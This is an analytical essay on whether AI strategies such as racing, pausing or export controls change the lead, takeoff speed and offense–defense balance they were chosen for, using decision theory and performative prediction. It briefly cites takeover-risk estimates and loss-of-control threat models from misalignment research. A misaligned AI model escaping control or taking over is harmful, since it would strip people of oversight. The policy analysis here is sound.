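# AI strategies that change the strategic regime they were chosen for

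## What is a strategic regime, and how does it guide the choice of an AI strategy?

An AI strategy is a government's or AI company's broad plan for how fast to develop advanced AI, whom to share it with and whom to keep it from. Some strategies aim to build the most capable systems before a rival does, while others aim for international limits on what anyone builds. Published advice on which strategy to follow is often conditional, because a strategy that suits a developer far ahead of its rivals may be reckless for one about to be overtaken.

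Advice on AI strategy often depends on how far ahead the leading developer is, on the speed of takeoff (the period in which AI systems take over AI research and move far past human ability), and on the offense–defense balance, which compares what attackers and defenders get for their effort. Together these variables form the *strategic regime* in which an actor chooses a strategy. A *regime-contingent recommendation* matches a strategy to a regime, as in "race if your lead is short". Following such a recommendation can change the regime, and the recommendation may then no longer fit.

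### Measuring the three variables

A *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. If one company has a model today that its nearest rival will match in nine months, the company's lead is nine months.

The length of the lead depends on the follower's pace as well as on the gap in capability. Suppose the leader is twelve points ahead on some capability scale and the follower gains one point a month, so the lead is a year. If stolen code then doubles the follower's pace, the lead drops to six months, although the gap is still twelve points at the time of the theft. Nobody can observe the follower's future pace, so in practice it is easier to ask how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The two numbers agree only if the follower takes as long to cover that ground as the leader did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025),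 a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists measuring the US lead among its open questions.

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from substantially automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. It can be measured in calendar time, with less time meaning a faster takeoff. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a point that could serve as the start in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked and revised. That point is when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. If that happened in January 2030 and AI far exceeded human experts by July, takeoff would have lasted six months. If AI didn't far exceed human experts until January 2040, takeoff would have lasted ten years.

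Other writers choose different start and end points. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, suggest measuring either the time AI takes to go from automating little of the economy to automating all of it, or the time it takes to go from subhuman to superintelligent. These periods could differ by years, since firms may take much longer to adopt a system than a laboratory takes to build it. Sarma and colleagues treat how fast AI capabilities grow and how fast society transforms as separate disputes.

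An early takeoff is also different from a fast one, since "early" refers to when takeoff begins and "fast" to how long it lasts. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, give his median estimate that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. That is an estimate of when takeoff starts, and accepting it does not commit anyone to a fast takeoff. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a US–China deal, proposed by Kokotajlo's own team, under which superintelligence would arrive only in 2040. An early, slow takeoff would give a government little time to prepare but years to correct its mistakes, while a late, fast one would give it decades to build institutions but perhaps only weeks to use them.

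Martin and colleagues expect later arrival of transformative AI to generally mean slower takeoff, because a longer path from today's systems to transformative ones implies more gradual progress. This is true of the average rate of progress between now and arrival, but takeoff speed here means the rate over the last stretch, which could still be fast.

The *offense–defense balance* compares the harm a unit of attacking effort does with the harm a unit of defending effort prevents. Martin and colleagues define it as the ease of causing destruction relative to the ease of preventing it once transformative AI is widely available, without giving a scale. The balance has no standard unit, but within a single domain an analyst can measure it in money. If $1,000 spent attacking hospital networks causes $50,000 of damage, and $1,000 spent protecting them prevents $10,000, the ratio is five to one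 in favour of attack. An AI tool that repairs software flaws cheaply would lower the ratio if hospitals used it, and one that exploits those flaws cheaply would raise it.

Barnett and Scher judge biological weapons much easier to make than to defend against, so a ratio for computer networks does not apply to biology. Martin and colleagues give a more general reason to expect attackers to benefit first. A single actor can attack as soon as the technology is mature, whereas a whole society has to adopt a defence through legal and consensual means. This difference favours the attacker more when society has less time to adapt.

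The variables also interact. A nine-month lead outlasts a six-month takeoff but covers less than a tenth of a ten-year one. Martin and colleagues argue that when diffusion, the spread of a capability to more actors, is slow relative to takeoff, large gaps can open between the leading projects and the pressure to race grows. If followers can always catch up, perhaps no state gains a strong advantage, and ordinary deterrence may keep the peace without binding agreements.

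### What published advice recommends, and in which regime

Martin and colleagues give the most explicit recommendations for which strategy to choose in which regime. They compare three strategies. Cooperative development uses national and international regulation to give trustworthy developers an edge, which they use to develop protective technology. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies nationalises its AI laboratories, formally or in effect, and races to build aligned systems first. A global moratorium slows or halts frontier development above some level of capability, mainly by controlling large training runs and the chips they need.

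Their two main variables are timelines and alignment difficulty. Timelines measure how long it will take for transformative AI to arrive, which they define as systems able to replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Under five years is short, five to twenty is medium, and more than twenty is long. Alignment difficulty measures how hard it is to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need techniques that are still experimental, such as probes that read a model's internal workings. From level 8 upwards, they need fundamentally new approaches, or the task is impossible. Takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance are further variables. The comparison assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts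 out with no preference among them, an assumption they call unrealistic.

They recommend cooperative development when timelines are long and alignment is easy, and if timelines are long enough, they prefer it however hard alignment is. It works best when takeoff is slow, so that regulators have time to learn and society has time to adopt defences, and when protective technologies arrive before the most dangerous offensive ones. They rule it out on very short timelines because the incentives to race or break agreements become too strong.

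Strategic advantage suits short timelines and easy or moderately difficult alignment. The paper is not entirely consistent on alignment, since its summary ties the strategy to easy alignment, but its interpretation of the comparison is that the strategy becomes more appealing as alignment gets harder. A fast takeoff helps because a prepared actor can then jump ahead and stay there. A balance that favours attack also helps, provided that the offensive advantage is large enough to separate the leader from everyone else but small enough for the leader to contain the technology.

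The case for a moratorium is strongest where alignment is very hard and timelines are short or medium, because it then makes no difference who wins the race. If timelines are extremely short, the paper leans towards a moratorium even if alignment is easy, since societies would have no time to adapt to misuse. If attack is easier than defence, that supports both a moratorium and the pursuit of strategic advantage. An offensive edge that only early movers will enjoy favours racing for it, while one that will persist or grow favours a moratorium. The prospect of a fast takeoff is a main reason to want a moratorium, but it also leaves governments less time to agree on one and set up enforcement.

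Martin and colleagues warn against pursuing their second strategy, strategic advantage, when AI timelines are medium or long. A state that seeks advantage this early can speed up AI progress and provoke an arms race without securing the advantage. A state can switch from cooperative development to either of the other strategies, but once it has started a race it will struggle to return to cooperation, because the race will have destroyed the trust that cooperation needs.

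One reader of the paper objected that it still made too little of this danger. Martin replied that preferring US to Chinese control of AI does not alone justify the strategy. Its advocates also need alignment to be easy or moderately difficult, and they need good evidence that an arms race is likely whatever they recommend. This evidence is important because, if a race is not already coming, the advice to race might create the situation that justifies it. Martin added that the paper's preferences assume certainty about timelines and difficulty, and that fully accounting for uncertainty would probably favour a moratorium more, although a half-successful one could be the worst outcome of all.

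In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ranks plans differently, by how much political will exists to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, and so by how much lead time developers could spend on safety. Plan A requires strong international cooperation, which allows about ten years and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, which it uses for alignment work before hurriedly handing over to AI systems. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the most useful work is to raise political will.

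Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives a figure of about 45 percent for Plan D, which it likens to today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. These are one researcher's tentative estimates. Plan A has the lowest risk but demands the most political will, so Greenblatt recommends that most effort go into Plans C and D, with particular weight on the staff and leadership of AI companies. The ten years of Plan A come from an agreement that slows everyone, so they are not a lead in the sense used here, whereas in Plans B and C one actor has to be ahead before it can risk slowing down.

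Barnett and Scher depend less on the regime for their recommendation and more for their account of how each alternative could fail. They describe four geopolitical scenarios:

- In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them for a global halt that might last decades.
- In the *US National Project*, the US government races to superintelligence and uses it to gain control over AI development worldwide.
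- *Light-Touch* continues roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little government intervention.
- In *Threat of Sabotage*, great powers keep AI below a danger threshold by threatening to disrupt each other's projects.

They favour the first and call the other three reckless. They think the National Project works only if the United States keeps a substantial lead, prevents proliferation, avoids sabotage and war, controls a rapid takeoff and then turns its technical superiority into stable international control. They rate its risks of losing control of AI, war and locking in a bad political order as high, and only its misuse risk as low.

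Threat of Sabotage works only if each state can detect and disrupt a rival's dangerous project before the rival gains a decisive advantage, so a fast enough takeoff would break the arrangement. Security in the main projects must also be strong enough to keep out terrorists while still letting rival states monitor them. Barnett and Scher think that visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they do not assume that this will last.

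A halt also depends on certain conditions. Barnett and Scher concede that it is difficult to implement and that political will for it is lacking, so they first ask for the ability to halt. They argue that building this ability does not require everyone to agree on how large the risks are. Their recommendation is therefore meant to hold across more regimes than a recommendation to race, but it still depends on their view that alignment is very hard and that loss of control is the default outcome.

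### Claimed effects of four strategies on the regime

So far the regime has been something an actor observes before choosing a strategy. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how their own decisions would change the outcome. They recommend asking instead how different strategies would change timelines and capabilities. The literature already contains scattered claims of this kind about racing, pausing, releasing AI technology and controlling exports.

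The hopeful case for racing is that, according to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), a safe organisation that invests very heavily would have highly capable systems much earlier than consumers do, and so more time for safety research before such systems become ubiquitous. But a lead over the general public is not necessarily a lead over a determined rival state. The warning about racing too early also weighs against this case. Martin and colleagues also link shorter timelines to a balance that favours attack, which implies that a race would tilt the balance towards attack if it brought transformative AI forward.

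Martin and colleagues think a pause gives societies time to build defences, but the leader can lose its lead if the most advanced and cautious developers slow down most. A pause can also leave an overhang, meaning computing power or methods that accumulate unused and allow a sudden jump when development resumes. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes both points about ineffective pauses, which may use up lead time and leave more computing power for a faster takeoff later. Its author still thinks a naive slowdown is probably better than none.

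Release ranges from publishing research to offering open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Total research transparency would be nice* accepts that full openness about research would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors. Martin and colleagues think wide use of aligned systems would help defence if protective uses come first, though wide use does not require open weights.

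Martin and colleagues place export controls under two opposed strategies. A state seeking strategic advantage may use them to hold back a rival and keep its lead, while the parties to a moratorium may use them, along with other limits on chip sales, to slow development everywhere.

The table gives the direction of each claim. "No claim" means that none of these works makes one.

| Strategy | Leader's lead | Takeoff speed | Offense–defense balance |
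|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Wider; no gain if begun too early | No claim about speed, only an earlier start | Towards attack (implied) |
| Pause | Narrower, if the leader slows most | Slower under a controlled agreement; faster afterwards if an overhang builds up | Towards defence |
| Release | Narrower | No claim | Towards attack; towards defence if protective uses come first |
| Control exports | Wider | Slower development, if the controls serve a global moratorium | No claim |

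## What goes wrong when a strategy changes the regime it was chosen for?

When a strategy changes the regime, the estimate that led an actor to choose it goes out of date. Sometimes this is harmless, but sometimes the strategy it recommended becomes the worst one available.

### An invented example

A country leads in AI and has to choose between racing (developing as fast as possible) and pacing (developing only as fast as safety work can keep up). When AI starts to automate AI research, the country's lead will be either short or long. The table gives invented chances of a good outcome in each case.

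| Strategy | Short lead | Long lead |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Pace | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The regime-contingent recommendation is to race when the lead is short, because a less careful rival may overtake a country that paces, and to pace when the lead is long, because the country can spend the extra time on safety.

The country's intelligence service puts the chance of a short lead at 80 percent. If that chance is the same whatever the country does, racing gives a good outcome with probability 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54. Pacing gives 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.48, so the country should race.

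But perhaps the 80 percent chance of a short lead holds only if the country races. Rivals who see it racing may speed up or try harder to steal its models. If it paces, they do less of both, and the chance of a short lead falls to 30 percent. Racing still gives 0.54, but pacing now gives 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.68. This example assumes that rivals respond this way. Researchers use equilibrium models of AI races to study whether real rivals would.

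Switching from racing to pacing would lower the value by 0.06 here if the chance of a short lead stayed at 80 percent. But the switch also reduces that chance to 30 percent, which adds 0.20. An analyst who treats the regime as fixed counts the loss and misses the larger gain.

The mistake is hard to notice afterwards. If p is the chance of a short lead, racing gives 0.70 − 0.20p and pacing gives 0.80 − 0.40p. The two are equal when p is 50 percent, so the advice is to race above that figure and to pace below it. Racing makes a short lead 80 percent likely, which still favors racing, and pacing makes it 30 percent likely, which still favors pacing. Both strategies are therefore *self-consistent*, meaning that each is the better choice given the chance of a short lead that it produces. But pacing gives 0.68 once its effect on p is counted, while racing gives 0.54. A racing country could review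 its decision every year, correctly conclude each time that racing suits a country with its prospects, and keep getting the worse result.

The best strategy can also fail to be self-consistent. Pacing beats racing's 0.54 whenever it brings the chance of a short lead below 65 percent. If it lowers the chance only to 60 percent, pacing gives 0.56 and is the better choice. But 60 percent is still above the switching point, so a country that paced and then reassessed its situation would conclude that it should race.

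### Why a strategy can be better in every regime and still lose

A strategy that does better in every regime can still be the worse choice, because the choice of strategy affects how likely each regime is. If the chance of a good outcome from racing with a long lead were 0.85 and the other numbers stayed the same, racing would be better than pacing by 0.10 with a short lead and by 0.05 with a long one. But racing would still make a short lead 80 percent likely, so its overall chance of a good outcome would be 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.57, compared with 0.68 for pacing. Racing does worse overall because it usually leaves the country with a short lead, and racing with a short lead is much worse than pacing with a long one.

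This argument for racing relies on *dominance reasoning*, the rule that an agent should prefer an act that has a better result in every possible state of the world. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* shows how this rule can fail, using the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 20 to the student without studying and 18 with studying, and failing is worth −3 and −5 respectively. Not studying is better by 2 whether the student passes or fails, but it is still a bad choice if studying makes passing much more likely.

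The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same point about nuclear disarmament in *The Logic of Decision*. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), that choosing the dominant act is correct on the added premise that the probability of each state is the same whichever act the agent performs. Believers in deterrence deny this premise. *Decision Theory* illustrates their view with numbers. War is worth −100 to an armed country and −50 to a disarmed one, while peace is worth 0 to an armed country and 50 to a disarmed one, so disarming is better by 50 whether or not there is war. But if war is 10 percent likely when the country arms and 80 percent likely when it disarms, arming has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30.

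A supporter of disarmament can defend the argument by claiming that nuclear weapons raise the chance of accidental war as much as they lower the chance of deliberate war. Disarming would then leave the overall chance of war unchanged, as the argument assumes, but that claim needs evidence. Someone who says a country should race because racing is better with either a short or a long lead likewise needs evidence that racing doesn't affect the length of the lead. Accounting for how a policy changes the odds favours the more aggressive policy in the disarmament case and the more restrained one in the invented AI case, so this reasoning doesn't inherently favour either.

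Two formulas make the difference exact. In the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, the expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all states S, of the utility of doing A in S multiplied by the probability of S:

EU(A) = Σ u(A, S) × P(S)

Jeffrey replaced the probability of S with the probability of S given A:

EU(A) = Σ u(A, S) × P(S | A)

When the states are independent of the acts, the formulas agree and dominance reasoning is safe. Savage knew that his formula needed this independence, and he required it of anyone setting up a decision problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also requires it of an adequate decision table.

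An analyst can often meet the condition by redefining the states. In the AI example, "short lead" and "long lead" depend on what the country does, but its rivals' disposition to respond need not. The next table defines the states by that disposition, with probabilities chosen to match the earlier ones.

| Rivals' disposition | Probability | Race | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead is short whatever the country does | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
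| Lead is short only if the country races | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lead is long whatever the country does | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Racing no longer does better in every state, because pacing does far better in the state where the lead is short only if the country races. The expected values are still 0.57 for racing and 0.68 for pacing, and Savage's formula now gives the right answer.

Decision theorists disagree about whether the dependence of states on acts has to be causal. If governments raced mainly when their spies reported a rival close behind, historical records would link racing with short leads, even if racing had no effect on leads. An analyst who took 80 and 30 percent from such records and put them into Jeffrey's formula would recommend pacing. But a government whose rival is already close cannot lengthen its lead by acting like governments whose rivals are far behind. *Decision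 Theory* gives the everyday example of a drinker who refuses a third cocktail because ordering it would be a sign of an addictive personality, even though refusing it does nothing to change that personality.

Causal decision theory was a response to problems of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities in an option's expected utility still depend on the option, but the theory takes this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, gives the standard dominance argument for informing on a partner in the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner spends less time in jail by informing, whatever the other does, and neither prisoner's choice affects the other's. If rivals watch what a country does and respond, its choice does affect theirs, so a causal decision theorist would reject the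 dominance argument for racing too.

In a later chapter called *Decision*, Jeffrey proposed a way to tell causes from symptoms. He suggests that an agent treats an act as promoting a state if the probability of the state given the act stays constant while the agent's probability of performing the act changes. He tests this on the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that one gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. With Jeffrey's illustrative numbers, a smoker who does not know which version of the gene they carry has a 9.3 percent chance of cancer given that they continue and 2.5 percent given that they quit. Once the smoker learns which version it is, the chance is the same whether they continue or quit, at 20 percent with the bad version and 1 percent with the good one. On this hypothesis, quitting would only be a sign of good health. Similarly, if a short lead is equally likely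 under racing and pacing once a government has read its spies' report, the government's choice between the two was never affecting the lead.

Jeffrey also had a concept close to self-consistency. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes how the second edition of Jeffrey's book introduced an equilibrium idea, *ratifiability*, into the theory of individual choice. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who has decided on it and updated their beliefs to reflect that decision. This can be a stricter test than self-consistency. A country that has decided to race, but knows that pacing would still calm its rivals, can see that pacing is better, so racing is not ratifiable. Racing counts as self-consistent only because the self-consistency test holds the regime fixed at whatever racing produces.

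### When following the advice reverses it

Racing may instead lengthen the lead, as its advocates hope. Returning to the first table, suppose that racing makes a short lead 20 percent likely and pacing makes it 80 percent likely. A country that races will probably have a long lead, for which the advice is to pace. If it paces, it will probably have a short lead, for which the advice is to race, so neither strategy is self-consistent.

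Racing throughout is still clearly better than pacing throughout, with a chance of 0.66 rather than 0.48. But a country that follows the advice as its circumstances change may do worse than one that ignores it and keeps racing. Suppose the country reviews its strategy annually and its lead takes a year to respond to each change. It then alternates between racing one year, with the poor prospects left by pacing (0.54), and pacing the next, with the good prospects left by racing (0.72). If the decisive moment is equally likely to come in either kind of year, the country's average chance is 0.63, compared with 0.66 if it always races.

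A country could instead race first to build a long lead and then pace for good. This beats racing throughout, which gives 0.66, only if more than three quarters of racing's effect on the chance of a short lead lasts until the outcome is settled. If all of the effect lasts, the chance of a short lead stays at 20 percent and pacing gives 0.72. If half lasts, the chance is 50 percent and pacing gives 0.60, so the country should have kept racing. If none lasts, the chance goes back to 80 percent and pacing gives 0.48. The threshold is three quarters because pacing gives more than 0.66 only when the chance of a short lead is below 35 percent.

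A lead based on chip factories that a rival cannot quickly copy might last that long, but one based on a training method would disappear sooner if the method leaked. Pacing also uses up the lead. If the leader stops and the follower keeps its speed, a nine-month lead is gone after nine months. The leading company in Greenblatt's Plan C has at most nine months for its alignment work.

Persistence matters just as much when racing shortens the lead. In the original example, pacing was best because it kept rivals calm. If rivals have already built laboratories and hired staff in response to a race, they may not slow down when the country does. Pacing from then on gives 0.48 and continuing to race gives 0.54, so the country does better to keep racing, although it should never have started. Martin and colleagues describe this kind of persistence when they claim that a state can move from cooperation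 to a race more easily than back again. Because of this persistence, evidence for continuing a race is not evidence that starting it was right.

### Stability and optimality

Machine-learning researchers study the same feedback in a more general form. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyses predictions that influence what they predict. If a bank rates a loan applicant as risky, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank is then using its model on a different population from the one it trained the model on.

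Let θ be the settings of the model, D(θ) the population of cases that results from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss when the model meets a case z. The expected loss from using settings θ′ on the population that settings θ produced is

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the population it has produced:

θₛ = argmin over θ′ of DPR(θₛ, θ′).

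A model is *performatively optimal* if it does best when each model faces the population that it would itself produce:

θₒ = argmin over θ of DPR(θ, θ).

In AI strategy, θ is the strategy, D(θ) is the regime it brings about, and the loss is the chance of a bad outcome. Self-consistency is then performative stability, and the best strategy is the performative optimum. The next table gives the chance of a good outcome for each strategy in each of the two regimes in the original example, where racing shortens the lead.

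| Strategy | Regime that racing brings about (short lead 80% likely) | Regime that pacing brings about (short lead 30% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Pace | 0.48 | 0.68 |

A test for self-consistency compares the numbers within one column. Racing is best in the left column and pacing is best in the right, so both pass. The search for the best strategy compares racing in the left column with pacing in the right, because only those combinations can last. A country might like to race in the calm that pacing creates, but racing would end that calm.

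Optimality is also harder to establish than stability. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that you can check stability from one model and the population it produces, whereas establishing optimality requires knowing what every alternative would have produced. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, add that data come only from models already in use, so finding the optimum requires extrapolating to models nobody has used. A government that has only ever raced can observe the left column but has to guess the right column.

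Many organisations deal with a changing population by retraining. They fit a model, deploy it, collect new data and fit again. In symbols, the next model θₜ₊₁ is the θ′ that minimises DPR(θₜ, θ′). A government that re-reads the conditional advice each year and adopts whatever suits its present regime is doing the same thing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

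ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the population can move when the model changes by one unit. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and a sharper curve determines the best response more firmly. β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so a ratio of 0.5 means the distance at least halves every time. Retraining therefore settles down when the environment reacts weakly compared with how firmly the data determine the best response.

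If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the prediction is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Someone who keeps changing the prediction to match the last outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The best fixed prediction is one half, which this process never reaches. Racing and pacing alternate in the same way when racing lengthens the lead, but in that case the best fixed choice is one of the two strategies in the cycle.

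Convergence does not guarantee a good result either. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and the environment reacts weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be uninformative in practice. In its example, each outcome z equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Suppose β and γ are 1, ε is 0.7, and θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The best response to each round's data is 0.7 times the previous θ, so retraining shrinks θ towards 0. But a model that stays at θ has a loss of −0.2θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges on the worst model available.

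The dominance example has this structure. When racing is better with both a short lead and a long one, it is the only self-consistent strategy, even though it is the worse of the two once its effect on the regime is counted. Miller and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker has to anticipate a model's effects before deploying it, because repeatedly correcting it afterwards leads only to stability.

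### What economists learned about policies that change behaviour

Economics has a version of this problem. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the statistical relationships economists used to compare policies would change when the policies did. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. But if a government raises inflation on purpose to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages and contracts, and the old relationship no longer holds. According to Lucas, a model estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another unless it also describes how people would adapt.

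The 80 percent chance of a short lead is open to the same criticism. If the intelligence service estimated it while the country was racing, it reflects how rivals behave towards a racing country. To predict how they would respond to pacing, the service would need to explain why they hurry. They might fear falling behind, in which case pacing could calm them, or they might want AI for commercial reasons and take little notice. The chances of a good outcome in the table could also change, since pacing with a short lead might be less dangerous if the rival close behind had also become more careful.

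Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes plans that become unattractive once they have worked. A government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain can say it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them drown. People who foresee this build on the plain, and the government ends up paying. Similarly, the promise of a patent monopoly encourages invention, but once the invention exists, society would gain by breaking the promise and letting everybody use it. Economists call such plans *time-inconsistent*.

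Pacing is time-inconsistent in the dominance example. It gives 0.68 by calming the country's rivals. Once they have relaxed, the country would do better to race, because racing while a short lead is only 30 percent likely gives 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.745. The gain lasts only if the outcome is settled before the rivals react. If they expect the country to switch to racing, they never relax. The country then faces an 80 percent chance of a short lead, races, and gets 0.57, which is 0.11 less than it would get if it could commit to pacing.

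In the original example, the country has no reason to switch from pacing to racing, because racing in the calm that pacing creates would give it only 0.64, less than the 0.68 it already gets. A self-consistent strategy therefore has a practical advantage, because whoever adopts it can keep to it without a treaty or an outside enforcer.

### Where the analogy with rivals is weak

The worked example requires only an estimate of how the regime would respond to each choice. The theorems about retraining rest on much stronger assumptions, which fit a contest between a few states or companies badly. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same population both times, but a rival remembers what happened before. If a country paces after ten years of racing, its rival may suspect a trick and respond quite differently than it would to a country that had always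 paced.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension in which the next population depends on both the current population and the model. This can represent a lead that shrinks gradually, and therefore the plan to race first and pace later. It still treats the environment as following a fixed rule, with no aims beyond those built into the rule.

Rivals can also act to influence the country's choice. In the lending case, applicants respond to the bank's model after the bank deploys it. Perdomo and colleagues show that the optimum is then the equilibrium of a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. But AI developers may choose at the same time and in secret. A rival might also speed up for a year, to its own disadvantage, to convince the country that pacing does not work. The country would then be mistaken to treat this behavior as a fixed fact about its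 rival.

Retraining works over many rounds, and the deployer can measure the loss after each. Kehrenberg and colleagues think that methods that need many samples are practical only where the deployer can easily simulate the response. A government might choose between racing and pacing only once or twice before takeoff, and some bad outcomes would leave no second attempt. It also cannot observe its regime the way a bank observes its borrowers, because its lead depends on how fast a rival will move. Even many rounds might not help if the rival responds in jumps, such as by starting a crash programme once it is sure that the leader is racing. The convergence result does not cover such a response, because it relies on small changes in the model producing small changes in the population.

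## Can one actor's choice, or even its stated plan, change the regime?

The worked examples assumed that rivals respond to what a country does. A common objection is that they don't, and that if we hold back, someone else will go ahead. On this view, an actor should treat the regime as fixed, because developers are replaceable and the technology will arrive at about the same time whoever builds it.

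Taken literally, the objection partly undermines itself. If a leader holds back and someone else goes ahead, the lead changes hands, so the leader's choice has altered one of the three variables that make up the regime. It could still be true that holding back doesn't affect when dangerous capabilities arrive, how fast takeoff is or whether attackers have the advantage.

### When is a developer replaceable?

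The claim that one developer's choice cannot change the regime is right only if another developer would build the same thing at about the same time, whether or not the first goes ahead. If the other developer would need an extra year, the first can delay the technology by a year by holding back. If the other developer can only copy, it will not build the technology until someone else has.

How long one developer can delay the first arrival of a capability depends on its position relative to other developers. Suppose labs A, B and C will reach some capability in ten, eleven and twelve months, and each is considering a three-month delay. The table shows what happens if no lab reacts to another's delay.

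| Who delays | When the first lab reaches the capability | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 10 | None |
| A alone | Month 11 | One month |
| B alone | Month 10 | None |
| C alone | Month 10 | None |
| All three | Month 13 | Three months |

A delay by B or C alone would change nothing, and a delay by A alone would gain only a month. But if all three labs go ahead for these reasons, they give up the three months they could have gained by all delaying.

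Real gaps seem to be small too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right and the remaining developers keep their present pace, one US company stopping alone would delay the frontier by a few months, and all of them stopping together would delay it by up to a year.

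Computing power is another measure of an actor's size. A company that uses a tenth of the world's frontier computing power removes at most that tenth by stopping, and removes none if it rents its chips to a rival. But a lab with few chips can have a large effect if it is the first to find a method that everyone else adopts.

Imitation is therefore the harder test for the objection. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. Researchers had long speculated that this would help. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked at scale, and they shifted their effort toward it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

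Four months is a short time to develop R1 from nothing, so DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already. We can't infer from this episode how much later R1 would have appeared without o1. But if followers do rely on the leader's work, they would take longer to replace a leader that stopped than their present pace suggests. For example, if a follower is six months behind and would move at half speed with nothing to copy, it would need twelve months to reach the point where the leader stopped.

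In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that his company, Anthropic, can do more to move other developers towards safer practices when it leads, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi says more bluntly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and that this induces others to race as well. A company in that position may conclude from its rivals' speed that they would go ahead without it, when part of that speed is a response to its own.

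Rivals may copy restraint too. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own influence, and he gives no figures. thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice because they want the job, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters in recruitment. Still, if Anthropic claims this much influence over its competitors' safety practices, it cannot easily deny that it also affects how fast they move.

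### One lab's choice and a rule for every lab

An adviser to lab B faces a different decision from an adviser to all three labs. "Your delay would gain nothing" is correct advice for B, but giving every lab the same reasoning loses three months. Published advice on AI strategy usually has many readers, so its author should ask what happens if all of them follow it.

The advice to do whatever you expect your rivals to do is especially prone to this problem. If each lab would rather slow down with the others than race, either outcome can hold as long as the labs expect it of one another, so which one they reach depends on those expectations.

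Whether better information would persuade labs to slow down depends on what each lab wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry that thinks a slowdown may soon be necessary but in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, better information would not change the labs' choices, and only enforceable rules would help. But if each lab would slow down provided the others did, convincing evidence that they were doing so might be enough.

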